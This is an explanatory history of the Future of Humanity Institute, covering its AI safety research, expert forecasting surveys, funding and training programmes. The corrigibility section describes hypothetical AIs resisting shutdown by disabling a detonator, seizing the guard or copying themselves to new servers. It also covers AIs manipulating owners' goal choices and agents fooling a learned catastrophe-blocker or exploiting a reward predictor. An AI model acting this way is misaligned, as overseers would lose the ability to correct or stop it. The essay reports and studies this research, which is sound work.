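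The thesis is only that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and these objections do not refute it. But it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not establish how likely people are to build systems with bad goals. To argue that this is likely, Bostrom also needs the claim that goals are difficult to specify.

A popular objection to that step is that an intelligent machine would know that nobody wanted paralysed faces. Bostrom answers that it would know but have no reason to care. Modern language models usually interpret ordinary instructions sensibly without anyone having to define every word for them, so telling a machine what we want has turned out to be easier than the book's examples suggest. Making sure the machine reliably acts on it is a different problem, which current methods solve only imperfectly.

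### Why a simple off switch fails

The most obvious safeguard is an off switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives people do not fully know, and a guard who will detonate explosives to destroy it if it turns against them. But the AI can respond to the threat by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

Suppose an AI is trying to cure cancer. It assigns a cure a value of 10 and expects an 80 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, so continuing is worth 8. Being destroyed is worth 0. The AI estimates a 5 per cent chance that the guard will press the button, so leaving the detonator alone has an expected value of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If it can disable the detonator at a loss of 0.1, the expected value is 8 − 0.1 = 7.9, so it does so even though its goal is benevolent.

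The designers could try to fix this by giving the AI a fixed reward for being shut down. If they set the reward at 9, the AI does better by provoking the guard into pressing the button, because it would get only 8 by working. If they set it at 5, leaving the detonator alone is worth (0.95 × 8) + (0.05 × 5) = 7.85, and disabling it is still slightly better. The right reward depends on what the AI currently expects to achieve, which changes as it learns.

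Armstrong proposed making the reward follow that expectation. If the guard presses the button, the AI receives the same value whether the explosives destroy it or fail. In the example, destruction now also counts as 8. Leaving the detonator alone is worth 8 and disabling it is worth 7.9, so the AI leaves it alone. It also gains nothing by provoking the guard.

| What the AI receives if the guard destroys it | Value of leaving the detonator alone | Value of disabling it | What the AI does |
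|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 7.9 | Disables it |
| A fixed 5 | 7.85 | 7.9 | Disables it |
| A fixed 9 | 8.05 | 7.9 | Tries to get itself destroyed |
| Whatever it expected from carrying on (8) | 8 | 7.9 | Leaves it alone |

In the online discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter observed that, as a side effect, an AI modified this way behaves as if it were certain how the crucial event would turn out. Armstrong's AI would plan as though the explosives would never work. The detonator therefore would not deter it from misbehaving, and people would be safe only if the guard noticed in time.

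The requirements listed in *Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, reveal a larger gap in indifference. For a switch to work well, the AI must not try to prevent people from pressing it, must not try to make them press it, and must want it to keep working. Indifference meets only the first two requirements. The AI in the example spares the detonator because disabling it would lose some utility. If taking the shortest path across the laboratory meant cutting the wire and saved 0.01, the AI would take that path. If it built a second AI, it would have no reason to give that one a switch. *Corrigibility* (2015), which Armstrong co-wrote with Yudkowsky and two others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, acknowledged this weakness and left the problem unsolved.

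In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind addressed a related problem in systems that learn by trial and error. For example, a robot might get a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for carrying boxes in from outside. If someone switches it off and brings it in whenever it rains, the interruptions reduce its rewards for going outside, and it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather. Armstrong and Orseau showed that this depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, calculates an action's value from the best the system could do afterwards, so interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run. Sarsa, another standard method, uses what actually happened next, including any interruption, but a small change to it removes the distortion.

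In the "off-switch game", a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Its goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6 on average, because the human will approve the action only when it is good. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the human in charge, which Armstrong's AI lacked. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain what the human wants, and weakens if the human often makes mistakes.

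Philosophers and computer scientists are still working on the problem of AI systems that resist being shut down. *The shutdown problem*, a more recent paper, is addressed to decision theorists, who study rational choice. It extends the worry from robots to purely digital agents, which might resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers.

### Learning what people want

FHI's researchers also studied value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their answers or behaviour, so its designers do not have to write the goal down. This avoids the paralysed faces but creates another danger. Suppose a machine will serve whichever of two goals its owner chooses, and could achieve 1 unit of the first or 3 units of the second. If it is built only to maximise its score, it has an incentive to talk its owner into the second goal.

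In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gave this manipulation of the learning process the name in the title and looked for designs that would rule it out. He found a complete solution for machines that hold a probability distribution over possible goals, but conceded that this requirement might be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the necessary features. For machines that can change their goals more freely, he adapted his earlier idea of indifference so that they would gain nothing by influencing which goals they adopted.

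Owain Evans, another FHI researcher, did more practical work. In *Trial without Error* (2017), he and three colleagues had a person watch an AI learning to play Atari video games and block any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life in an avoidable way. They then trained a second program to imitate the person and take over the blocking. This prevented all of the simple catastrophes, but when the catastrophes were more complicated, the AI found situations that fooled the second program. The researchers also calculated that the human labour required would become impractical in harder environments.

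DeepMind and OpenAI published the most influential method of this kind in a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Jan Leike, a co-author, explained it to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. A person watches two short video clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns from many such choices to estimate how a person would judge new behaviour. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the robot to score well with the predictor. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, although a formula for a good backflip would have been very hard to write.

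Leike also described how the method failed when people stopped giving feedback partway through. The robot moved on to behaviour that the predictor had never seen, but the predictor kept giving confident scores. The robot then learned strange movements that scored well and looked nothing like what anyone wanted. This is Bostrom's problem of a badly specified goal, except that the error is in a learned estimate.

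The technique, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training large language models. FHI's share in it is smaller than some accounts suggest. Ough's book credits it to Leike and Christiano "after a period at FHI". Leike spent about six months there as a postdoctoral researcher before joining DeepMind. Christiano led the research for the paper, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an AI evaluation organisation he once advised. But he went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017, and Filan introduces him as an FHI research associate, a title Leike also held while working full-time at DeepMind. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the magazine version of the chapter, mentions only Leike, and the record supports that more cautious wording.

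Evans's best-known contribution was TruthfulQA, a test he released with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton in 2021 to measure whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting false answer is that you will get arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

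The best model of the time, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The paper's explanation was that a model trained to imitate text from the internet also learns to imitate its mistakes, and a larger model imitates them better. This was a concrete case of a system doing what its training rewarded instead of what its users wanted. The scores probably exaggerate how often the models were wrong in ordinary use, because more than half of the questions were chosen after GPT-3 had got them wrong. They are now mainly of historical interest, since developers soon began to train models on human feedback as well as on raw text.

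### Many services or one agent

The strongest criticism of the book's overall picture came from inside the institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities need not belong to a single agent with goals of its own. Companies build software to do particular jobs. One system might translate documents, another might design circuits and a third might check the designs, each with limited time and computing power. Together, he argued, such services could do everything people hoped to get from a superintelligence.

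Drexler applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI research consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one by one. AI would then improve faster and faster without any single machine rewriting itself. On this view, people could choose not to build the dangerous agent in Bostrom's book, because it offers little that the services do not. Drexler still saw risks, especially from how people might use such powerful tools.

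Sandberg thinks the report, which Drexler wrote just before large language models transformed the field, anticipated much of what followed. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, similarly told Ough that forecasts in the style of the paperclip maximiser looked outmoded, because AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over. Baum thought it harsh to call the older picture a mistake, and added that the technology might change direction and make it look right again.

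It has partly done so. By late 2026 the leading models often work as agents. Given an objective, they plan, write and run code, use other software and continue for hours with little supervision. Developers built them this way because customers will pay for a system that finishes a job. Drexler was right that people could divide advanced AI into many limited tasks, but he underestimated the demand for general agents, and one general model now does work that he expected to be spread among specialised services. Baum was right about the number of systems, as there are now a great many agents from several companies, often working in teams.

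Having many agents changes the form of the danger but does not remove it. Christiano told Filan that he imagined a society in which machines did almost all of the important intellectual work, as if every person had ten bad employees. By default, he expected people to gradually lose track of what was happening, rather than one dramatic escape. They would be unable to take the work back because nothing else could do it as efficiently. Thousands of agents running on one model may also share its faults, which would make them less able to protect against one another than thousands of independent systems.

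### Asking the experts

The urgency of Bostrom's argument depended on when human-level AI would arrive, though the argument itself did not. In a paper first written in 1997, he had estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Such estimates rest on assumptions about how much computing a brain does and are little help in predicting when anyone will write the software, so FHI began asking specialists directly.

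Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 participants at the 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. In 2016, Katja Grace, with Evans and others, surveyed researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2017. Grace repeated the survey without FHI in 2022 and 2023, receiving 2,778 replies in 2023.

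| Survey | Replies | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two give the median answer, while the last two combine everyone's forecasts into a single curve. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used a higher standard, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Attendees of the 2011 conference had chosen to spend time discussing advanced AI, so they were not a neutral sample.

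The forecasts depended heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all human tasks within about 45 years, but all human jobs only within about 120, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Sandberg accepts that the surveys showed little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts. The surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers believed, including about the dangers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave roughly a one in three chance that the development of such machines would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. The median respondent in 2016 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent.

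The forecasts have tended to shorten, with the 50 per cent date moving from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Some of the more specific predictions have also come true early. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still cannot do every human task better and more cheaply than people, so the main forecasts cannot yet be judged, but the 2016 respondents look too cautious.

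### The effect on AI laboratories

Bostrom's book quickly attracted readers who would finance and run AI companies. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Musk soon donated to FHI. Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015.

Staff also went to the laboratories. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he had come to FHI to do theoretical research, and left when he decided that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team was still small and was collaborating with both OpenAI and FHI. After four years there he moved to OpenAI. Filan (2023) interviewed him in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* when he was about to lead a new team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team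 planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. Leike has since moved to the AI company Anthropic.

His career suggests why FHI could start this research but not keep it. Theoretical work needed time and little equipment, so the institute could support it, but experiments on the most advanced models needed engineers and a great deal of computing power, which were mostly at companies. Among the other technical staff, Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI, and Grace helped to start AI Impacts, which collects evidence about the future of AI. Ough counts dozens of former FHI people in laboratories, think tanks and government agencies, although many came from the governance team rather than technical research.

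Ough also raises the possibility that the book encouraged people to build advanced AI. A vivid account of how powerful AI could become can attract people as well as warn them, and chief executives such as Altman might have been less aware of that power without it. The timing is suggestive, since Altman praised the book in the same year that he helped to found OpenAI. But Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders had set out to build general AI by 2010, when Bostrom's book was still a draft, and advances in machine learning would have attracted investors anyway. Nobody has shown how much difference the book made to either company.

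Training on human feedback is a clearer case of safety research helping to speed up AI. It began as a step towards machines that would do what people wanted, but it also made language models much more pleasant and useful to talk to. OpenAI used it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race in late 2022.

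## Who paid for the institute, and on what terms

The institute's turn to AI changed who funded it. Until about 2014, most of its money came from James Martin's gift to Oxford and from an insurance company. After Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, more of it came from donors who shared his worries about AI, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy.

The table starts with the sums Sandberg gives and adds detail from the funders' announcements where they exist. Open Philanthropy has published its figures, as has the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Sandberg is the only source for the sums from the Martin School, Amlin and the European Research Council.

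| Funder | Years | Sum | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Martin School | 2006–12 | £1.3m | An initial award for three years, with extensions |
| Martin School, second programme | 2012–14 | £1.2m | Research on future technology and its social effects |
| One private donor | 2012–14 | £225,000 | A supplement to the second programme |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–16 | £0.9m | Research on the risks of insurers' models |
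| Other private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m (about £1.2m) | Three AI projects, the largest shared with Cambridge |
| European Research Council | By early 2017 | €2m (about £1.5m) | A project on decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $115,652 | The hiring of a biosecurity specialist |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.62m | General support, mostly for reserves |
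| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.4m | £6m at the start, the rest dependent on hiring |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020–21 | $5.6m in three grants | Doctoral places and training for young researchers |
| Open Philanthropy | Undated | $430,000 in two grants | Administration, and a survey of economists |

Sandberg says that between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60 per cent of its funding from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The first five rows of the table match that split to the nearest ten per cent. They add up to £4.385 million, of which the School's £2.5 million is 57 per cent, Amlin's share is 21 per cent and private gifts are 22 per cent. Sandberg's wording leaves unclear whether the £760,000 in private gifts includes the single gift of £225,000. If it does, the total falls to £4.16 million and the shares become 60, 22 and 18 per cent, which round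 to the same split.

But it leaves out the research grants that FHI won elsewhere. One was for ENHANCE, the early European project on human enhancement, for which Sandberg gives no sum. The awards from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council are also missing, perhaps because FHI spent most of that money after 2016. Including those two awards raises the total to about £7.1 million and lowers the School's share to about 35 per cent.

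At its maximum, the 2018 grant was worth about one and a half times all the earlier grants in the table combined, which come to roughly £8.8 million over 12 years. It was to last three years, so it offered nearly £4.5 million a year to an institute whose total annual income had recently been about £1 million. The £6 million that came without waiting for new appointments was alone more than Sandberg's total for 2005 to 2016. The Oxford Martin School called the 2018 grant the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

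### What the early funders asked for

Martin's money came on generous terms. The School's second programme was meant to analyse long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, which covered most of what FHI already wanted to study. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers working under the programme, estimated that automation might put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. The figure became famous, though Sandberg says people often misunderstand it.

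Other grants were narrower. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment in which someone from the institute explained why its research looked so scattered. FHI had too little unrestricted money for its general work, so it took academic grants for less relevant projects. The commenter feared that private donors would see those projects and decide not to give, leaving FHI as dependent on academic grants as before.

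Amlin's grant is the clearest case of a funder choosing the research question. Insurers price cover against floods or hurricanes using catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many possible disasters and estimate the losses. Good models are expensive to build, so most companies license them from a few specialist firms. Amlin wanted to know whether relying on the same few models could endanger the whole industry, much as shared assumptions about American mortgages had helped to cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

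Suppose any given model has a 5 per cent chance of badly underestimating some kind of flood. If ten insurers all use the same model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten are wrong together. If each uses its own model and the errors are independent, that chance falls to about one in ten trillion. On average, the same number of insurers make the mistake in both cases, but insurers who share a model all make it at once, and there may be none left with the money to pay claims.

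Real models are never that independent. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, the project's 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, points out that different models fitted to the same historical data tend to share errors. It cites an experiment in which programmers working separately on the same software made similar mistakes in the same places. Having more models therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests.

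The white paper also describes losses that a model can miss. In 2011 Thailand's worst floods in 50 years hit industrial estates that supplied much of the world's hard drives. Catastrophe models allowed for damage to buildings, but not for the losses of distant companies that could no longer get parts. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, put its liability at £1.4 billion. As another example, the paper applies Ord and colleagues' argument about mistaken safety reports to nuclear power. Engineers put the chance of a meltdown at about one in a million per reactor per year, but three major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years suggest a rate about 200 times higher.

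Much of the paper is about how people use models. Regulators were preparing to let European insurers calculate their required capital with their own models if the regulator approved them. The working party warned that regulators would look hardest at models that gave unexpected answers, which would push companies towards the same approved methods. It also worried about managers who could get a risk figure at the press of a button and no longer heard from the specialist who knew its limits.

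It proposed a scorecard that insurers and regulators could use to check for such habits. The working party presented this as a guide to good practice more than an exact measure of risk, and the paper does not establish how likely an industry-wide failure is. Heinrich and Sabuco (2019) later tested the mechanism in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, using simulated companies that collect premiums and face rare but very large losses. When the companies relied on too few models, more of them defaulted and the industry made less profit. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own losses, reduced the problem but did not remove it. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but a simulation cannot show how fragile the real market is.

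The project was serious work with a clear link to FHI's interest in how experts underestimate risk, but it took up much of a small institute's time. According to Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), 30 academics and practitioners contributed, including six Oxford researchers, among them Sandberg, Owain Evans and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Sandberg calls the collaboration useful but "not a natural fit", though Ough reports that he found the subject fascinating. FHI later passed the research on to another Oxford institute. When Sandberg summed up the findings in *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), he held a research fellowship from AXA, another insurer.

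### Elon Musk's share

In January 2015, after a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The charity held an open competition for the first part of the money. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, according to the charity's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

Musk capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required the charity to pay it out evenly over three years. That made it hard to support shorter projects, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which also allowed the judges to accept more proposals. The grants limited overheads, the share a university takes to pay for buildings and administration, to 15 per cent. A low limit can leave the university to cover some of those costs itself, and some applicants were unsure whether to negotiate the limit with their universities.

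Bostrom won the largest award, $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy. FHI shared this award with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Two other FHI researchers won smaller grants. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to study whether AI safety researchers should work on near or distant problems (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, 2016). Evans received the other grant, for work on value learning that allowed for people's bad planning and impulsive choices. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI is correct only if it includes Cambridge's share of the joint centre's money.

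Musk supplied about five-sixths of the money in the round. Five-sixths of $1.8 million is $1.5 million, or about £1 million, which is probably the most FHI received from him by this route. He may also have given money directly, since the institute's fundraising page listed him and the Future of Life Institute separately among its main funders, but Sandberg records no direct gift. Even if all £760,000 from "other private donors" had come from Musk, his total would have been about a ninth of what Open Philanthropy gave.

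Elon Musk did fund FHI, but he provided only a modest part of its income, and press coverage often made it easy to mistake him for its main patron. The university itself began this with its 2015 announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial*, although the text also credited Open Philanthropy. When FHI closed nine years later, the Oxford Times opened its report by saying that the institute had once received money from Musk, and 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* also named him as a funder. Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a hazard to the institute's reputation.

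Musk's gift probably mattered more to the field than to FHI. Most winners of the grant competition it funded worked at other institutions. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic research on AI risk.

### Open Philanthropy's terms

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of £1.62 million gave FHI more freedom than almost any earlier grant. The foundation explained in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) that FHI would put £1 million of it into its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to more than a year's spending. Academic grants are irregular and hard to predict. With larger reserves, FHI could offer jobs without waiting for the result of a grant application and could keep researchers on between grants.

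Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for the foundation, considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. The foundation also published its doubts. Much of FHI's most valuable work seemed to come from Bostrom. His own research already had funding and he gave junior colleagues little guidance, so doubling the budget might produce much less than twice the benefit. The foundation also thought FHI had little policy experience and limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology.

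In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered about eight times as much as it had in 2017. This partly addressed its worry about guidance, because the largest parts went to a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and to the teams working on biosecurity and AI governance, rather than to Bostrom's own research. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as "generous and unrestricted", but only the 2017 grant really fits that description. The foundation divided the 2018 money by purpose. Researchers could choose their questions within broad subjects, but more than half of the package's maximum value depended on whether FHI could hire.

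Less restrictive funding also weakened FHI's ties to the rest of academia. The early pressure to publish in journals eased because Open Philanthropy planned to judge its 2017 grant by other criteria. Its six questions for later review included what the new staff had produced, which piece of research had mattered most and how FHI's collaborations with AI companies were going. None was about journals or FHI's standing among philosophers.

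Money with fewer obligations was a great improvement for FHI's staff, who could spend their time on what they thought most important. But other academics now had fewer occasions to examine their work, and the faculty had fewer familiar signs by which to judge it. Ough thinks that FHI and the faculty grew further apart in how they valued research as this money came in. That seems plausible, although the faculty has never said so.

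### Why much of the 2018 grant went unspent

Open Philanthropy's page on the 2018 package, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives the maximum as £13,428,434. The foundation updated the amount it had committed several times, most recently in January 2021, to $12,250,810. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is £9.4 million, or 70 per cent of the maximum. The other £4 million or so still depended on hiring.

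Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, but gives no figure. He blames the faculty, which in his view could not process appointments fast enough and then froze hiring in 2020. Most of an institute's costs are salaries, so it could hardly spend that much without new staff. The timing made this worse, because the freeze began in the last year of a planned three-year package.

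Some of the unspent money was probably the £4 million that the foundation had never committed. The university would not have held this money, so it could not have kept it. It is unclear how much of the committed £9.4 million was also left over. There seems to be no public record of whether the university returned the remainder or agreed with Open Philanthropy to use it for something else.

Money from the grant might have gone to the Future of Humanity Foundation, a separate charity that Bostrom chaired and that existed partly to support FHI. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Future of Humanity Foundation*, shows an income of £270,350 in the year to March 2022, far too little to include millions of pounds from the grant. The charity's accounts for the next two years were still overdue in August 2025, so a later transfer is possible, but nothing in the entry points to one.

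Open Philanthropy kept giving FHI new money while much of its earlier funding was still unspent. In 2020 it paid for doctoral places and for new members of the training programme. In 2021 it recommended another $3.1 million over two years for young researchers, to be paid through the university, even though a fundraising freeze was already in force. The likeliest explanation is that the 2018 package consisted of several awards, and FHI could not simply use money meant for a biosecurity post to support a student. The 2021 grant also suggests that the faculty did not apply the freeze to everything.

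Another of the foundation's later grants provided $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. The money could pay for some of the help that FHI found hard to get from the faculty, but it could not give the institute the power to appoint university staff.

### Depending on one foundation

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totaling $20.4 million. That is about two-thirds of all the money in the table, and nearly all of what came after 2017. The next-largest funder of the same kind, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given just under $250,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

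Open Philanthropy, FHI's one large donor, was still making grants after the faculty had stopped most hiring. Sandberg complained that the institute could not use the money it had.

A less obvious danger is that researchers will avoid conclusions their funder might dislike. Cremer reported this fear in 2021, and people involved in funding disputed it. FHI and its main funder were close. Beckstead co-wrote reports for the institute in 2014, including one for the Amlin project, and later investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants for the foundation. In November 2020 he became a trustee of the charity that Bostrom chaired. The foundation also counted it in FHI's favour that the staff's values were close to those of effective altruism. The magazine that published Ough's history of the institute receives money from Open Philanthropy too.

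This kind of closeness helps a funder understand unusual research but makes it harder to judge that research as an outsider would. The foundation's published doubts about FHI suggest that it could still judge the institute critically in 2017, and a committee rather than a single investigator set the size of the grants in 2020 and 2021. There is also little sign that the foundation's money changed what FHI studied, since the institute had turned to AI years before the first grant. The money had more effect on the institute's size and on which of its teams grew.

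FHI's growth also made it more dependent on the faculty. Open Philanthropy could pay for dozens of staff, but the faculty still controlled their appointments. Ough reports that FHI asked the foundation to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that the institute should have more autonomy, and that staff said the university took this badly.

More donors would not have solved that problem, because FHI would still have needed the faculty's permission to hire anyone with their money. During the pandemic FHI turned down money for a forecasting project because accepting it would have been too complicated for the university. In 2022 its staff hoped the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried would become a second very rich patron, but his business collapsed that autumn.

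## The Research Scholars Programme

Many people applied for FHI's research posts, but Sandberg writes that staff often found applicants too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme to train its own researchers. It employed promising young scholars for two years so they could learn, join the institute's work and decide what was worth studying.

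Owen Cotton-Barratt, who designed and led the programme, had himself specialised narrowly, with a doctorate in geometric group theory, an obscure area that combines algebra and topology. He told Wiblin and Harris in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (2018) that he had picked problems because they fascinated him. He started to ask whether the answers mattered only when he met FHI's researchers, near the end of his doctorate.

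Cotton-Barratt thought people on the usual academic path faced that question too late. Hardly anyone took a doctorate in the subjects FHI studied, so people who wanted to enter the field lacked the research experience they needed to get a job in it. Many who did start a doctorate discovered years later that they had chosen the wrong topic. Changing direction after a doctorate hurt their careers, because universities judge academics by what they have produced since then. Exploring before starting one did less harm, and Cotton-Barratt wanted to pay people to do that.

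Two years later, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described the shortage more broadly. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he said that effective altruism lacked people who were good at working out what to do when the possibilities were almost endless. He saw research as one of many uses for such people.

### How the programme worked

Scholars were university employees on two-year contracts, with salaries based on experience. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page described their work as driven by macrostrategy, FHI's name for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. A scholar could write papers, build software, run workshops or advise a government, provided they chose the work by first considering its likely long-term consequences. Everyone had to do some research, but people planning careers in policy or grant-making could apply.

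By 2020 the programme had a fair amount of optional structure. Four times a year scholars could take on a supervised six-week project, and in the second year they were meant to spend three to six months on a larger project with a useful result. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and picked an advisory board to review their work every quarter. Scholars still decided how to spend most of their time. FHI discouraged people who wanted detailed management, and told those who already knew their long-term subject that they might do better to start a doctorate straight away.

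The application tested the skill that the programme was supposed to teach. Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects they thought would be valuable, then sketched two of the projects and gave their biggest doubts about each. They did not have to pursue any of these ideas if they got in. Those who passed the first stage did a trial task, and the best went on to an interview.

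Nine of about 150 applicants (6 per cent) joined the first cohort, which started in October 2018, and ten of about 250 (4 per cent) joined the second. A few others turned down offers. FHI planned to take eight more people in a third round, which opened in August 2020. These figures come from the discussion below Hadshar (2020), *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a collection of scholars' comments compiled by Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager.

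The programme recruited partly from outside the institute's circle. A member of the selection committee recalled that just under half of those chosen were strangers to the whole committee, and that about half of the rest had spoken to only one member, once. One scholar in the first cohort, who already worked for an effective altruism organisation in Berlin, had never heard of four of the other eight scholars.

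The programme also let FHI consider people without the conventional academic record that, according to Sandberg, its selection panels had favoured. Applicants needed aptitude but not much research experience. FHI still expected most junior applicants to have, or be finishing, a technical degree, and advised them to name at least one academic referee. The programme therefore helped able beginners join FHI, but did little for experienced people from outside academia.

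### Doctoral scholarships and summer fellowships

FHI launched a doctoral scheme in the same year. The *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting a DPhil (Oxford's doctorate) in autumn 2019. FHI could invite students to apply for a scholarship only after an Oxford department had accepted them, which limited how unusual their research could be. This arrangement also let FHI support research well beyond philosophy, and Sandberg lists scholars in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Scholars received desks at the institute and could take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

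The summer fellowship was much shorter. FHI took it over in 2020 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that no longer wanted to run it, and the pandemic forced the organisers to hold it online. Ough calls it a programme for undergraduates, but according to the organisers' *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, the fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. About 300 people applied and 27 took part. Nearly half of the fellows worked on AI governance.

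The table compares the three schemes. The figure for doctoral students' living expenses comes from a call for applicants summarised in Live Forever Club's *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019).

| | Research scholars | Doctoral scholars | Summer fellows, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | A full doctorate | Six weeks |
| Pay | A university salary | Fees and at least £19,000 a year | A stipend |
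| Who selected them | FHI | An Oxford department, then FHI | FHI |
| Main work | Whatever the scholar thought most valuable | A thesis | Usually one project with a mentor |
| Places | 9, then 10, with 8 more planned | Up to 8 in the first year | 27 |

Research scholars helped to run the summer fellowship and could mentor the fellows, which gave them practice in a scarce skill. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the field had many potential researchers and too few people able to guide them. The fellowship's organisers were therefore surprised by how easily they found 18 volunteers, from FHI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, to mentor 24 of the 27 fellows.

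The fellows rated each part of the summer on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). Mentoring scored highest, at 1.73, while introductions to FHI's staff scored 1.67 and a default online office scored 0.06. The organisers thought most of the benefit came from contacts, new skills and changes of career plan, and much less from the research the fellows finished.

### What the scholars said about it

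About 11 of the first 19 research scholars answered Hadshar's questions, and most of them valued the freedom above everything else. One, who had used the programme to get established in a new field, said joining was the best career decision available at the time. Several praised the conversations with colleagues and the support for personal difficulties.

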